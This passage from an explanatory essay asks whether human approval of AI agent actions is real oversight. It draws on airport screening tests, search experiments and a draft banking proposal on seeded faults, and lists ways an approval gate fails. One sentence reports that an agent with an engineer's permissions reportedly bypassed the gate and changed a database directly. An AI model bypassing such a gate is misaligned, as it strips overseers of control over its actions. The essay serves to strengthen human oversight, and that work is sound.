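But the airport scores were useful for comparing officers, because those who did better on inserted threats also did better on a certification test. Officers objected to 65% of the images as unrealistic when the threat was added to loose items in a tray, but to only 8% when it was inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend adding threats to bags more often, but still using some trays so that officers keep checking them. By analogy, a company should hide most faults in detailed requests and a few in simple ones.

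Tests can also be hard to keep secret. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its officers. As well as projected images, the TSA uses people who try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015, it hired a contractor to repeat these covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Officers did worse in the contractor's tests, so the TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

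The likely reason is that officers had recognised the testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the officers would not know. The gap narrowed over the next six months, which TSA officials attributed to better communication with the local managers. The database company could have someone outside the approvers' team write and schedule at least some of its test faults, and compare the results with those from the team's own tests.

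Tests can also stop without anyone noticing. If a company ran no tests in a month, the absence of missed faults that month is not evidence that the gate works. The TSA switched off threat image projection on some new X-ray machines for long periods because the software was incompatible. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and the TSA had no regular process for checking which airports had reported.

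Knowing that tests occur also changes how people search. In the laboratory experiments of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for rare letters in crowded displays. In some blocks, the experimenters added displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, these extra displays raised the share of ordinary targets students found from 68% to 76%, mainly by making targets seem more common.

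If the database company tests continuously, its approvers may get better at catching real faults, and the measured rate will describe the gate as it normally runs. If the company tests for three months and stops, the rate may fall once the tests end. Any improvement may also be limited to the kinds of fault the company seeds. When the students looked for two different letters and the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Similarly, approvers tested only with failed disk checks may get no better at catching other faults.

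False alarms stayed rare in the same experiments, whereas bursts of frequent targets had increased them in the earlier visual searches. That is encouraging, but confirming that a database repair is unsafe is harder than confirming that a letter is a T.

The objection about trust is the hardest to answer with data. Approvers may feel that managers are setting traps, especially if a missed fault affects their pay. Individual scores are also too imprecise to justify punishment. If one approver catches 10 of 20 faults and another catches 14, the difference could easily be luck. Airports can collect far more data. The airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied showed each stored threat about 375 times a year on average. A repair team should use its results mainly to judge the gate, and offer practice to anyone who misses a fault.

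In 2017, the TSA reported that threat image projection kept officers vigilant but did not help it design training, because the system inserts threats at random. The database company chooses its own test faults, so it could learn more by recording which kinds approvers miss.

### Finding out which part failed

A missed fault shows that something is wrong but not what to fix. These signs can narrow it down:

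| Failure | Signs in the records | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate was never reached | The database's own log contains a change with no matching request | Send a harmless command without approval |
| The request was unreadable | Approvers take their time but still miss the fault, or disagree widely | Ask an expert with no time limit to find the fault from the request alone |
| The approver did not look | The fault was plain, but the approver never opened the evidence or decided within seconds | Show the same request to a rested colleague |
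| The approver could not refuse | The approver noted a doubt and approved anyway, or refusals stop when downtime is costly | Interview approvers in confidence, and find out what happened after past refusals |
| The approval covered a different action | The executed command, script or target differs from the approved one | Change a harmless request after approval and see whether the executor stops it |
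| An exception stayed open | Unreviewed changes continue after the expiry time | List all open exceptions, then send a harmless command under each expired one |

It makes sense to start with the failures that can be confirmed from the records: a missing request, a command that changed after approval or an expired exception. Training approvers will not fix these.

Seeded faults won't reveal all failures either, because every seeded fault goes through the gate. Approvers could catch every seeded fault while an agent with an engineer's permissions bypasses the gate and changes the database directly, as reportedly happened at AWS. If 15% of harmful changes bypass the gate, approvers who catch 70% of the rest stop only about 60% of all harmful changes.

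The other three failures can look the same at first, because each ends with someone approving a harmful repair. Suppose an approver allows a rebuild although the disk check never finished. If the request left this out, the company has to fix the request. If the approver missed it after handling 40 requests that afternoon, the company should reduce the load. If the approver saw it but was afraid to prolong the outage, managers need to change how they judge downtime, because more training wouldn't help.

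### A proposal from financial services

Banks face the same problem when they tell a regulator or a customer that a person approves what their agents do. Federal banking agencies revised the US guidance on model risk in April 2026, but it doesn't cover AI agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a standard record for each agent. The record would state, in testable terms, how independently the agent acts, where it works, what it may do and what contains it.

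The proposal has five levels of autonomy. At the middle level, a person approves every material action. At the next level up, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A bank could claim the middle level only if its records showed that approvers examined requests. If they approved by reflex, the agent would be classified at the higher level, even if its settings required approval.

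Evidence on whether the gate works would include decision times, the shares of proposals that approvers changed and rejected, whether the request included what the action would affect and its consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. Hsu and colleagues also suggest using seeded faults, which they call "habituation testing".

This rightly puts the burden of proof on the bank, which could no longer cite an approval button as evidence of human control. Rejection rates are weak evidence of careful review, because a bank could raise its own by refusing sound proposals. The seeded faults are much better evidence.

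The record can expire before the company has enough test results. In the draft's two examples, it lasts one month, or less if the model or its tools change materially. At four seeded faults a month, the database company would have only four results by then. Catching three of them would give an interval of 30% to 95% for the catch rate. To narrow that, the company would have to combine results from several versions of the agent, even though a new version may make mistakes that don't resemble the old faults.

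Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which patterns in the records indicate careful review. They call for labour protections and safeguards against using the tests to punish staff. They note that institutions have an incentive to classify their own agents favourably. An independent assessor could help, but would still depend on the bank's own approval records.

### The missing long-term studies

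Even a well-run test covers only a few months of approvers' behavior. People who work with an agent for years may lose the skill to diagnose faults themselves, or gradually stop questioning the agent. Bilal and colleagues looked for evidence on this in network and IT operations, in a search that ended on 28 August 2026. They found no study whose main purpose was to follow people working with a deployed AI agent over a long period.

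The closest studies were much narrower. In some, engineers responsible for an incident rated the AI's diagnosis for correctness or readability. In another, operators confirmed that a system had understood their instructions. None measured automation bias, fatigue, loss of skill or the quality of handovers over sustained use. The search did not cover other fields or studies published after August. In September, Hsu and colleagues still listed as an open question whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

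Until such studies exist, companies can collect some of the evidence themselves. Bilal and colleagues suggest regular exercises in which engineers work without the agent, and audits in which they reconstruct why someone made a change. The database company could also hand an unfinished incident to a second engineer and see whether the records are enough for that engineer to continue safely.

Measuring a decline in the detection rate is harder. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 70% to 50%, the company would need about 93 seeded faults before the fall and another 93 after it. At four a month, each set would take almost two years. Several companies with similar gates could get an answer much sooner by using the same kinds of faults and pooling their results.
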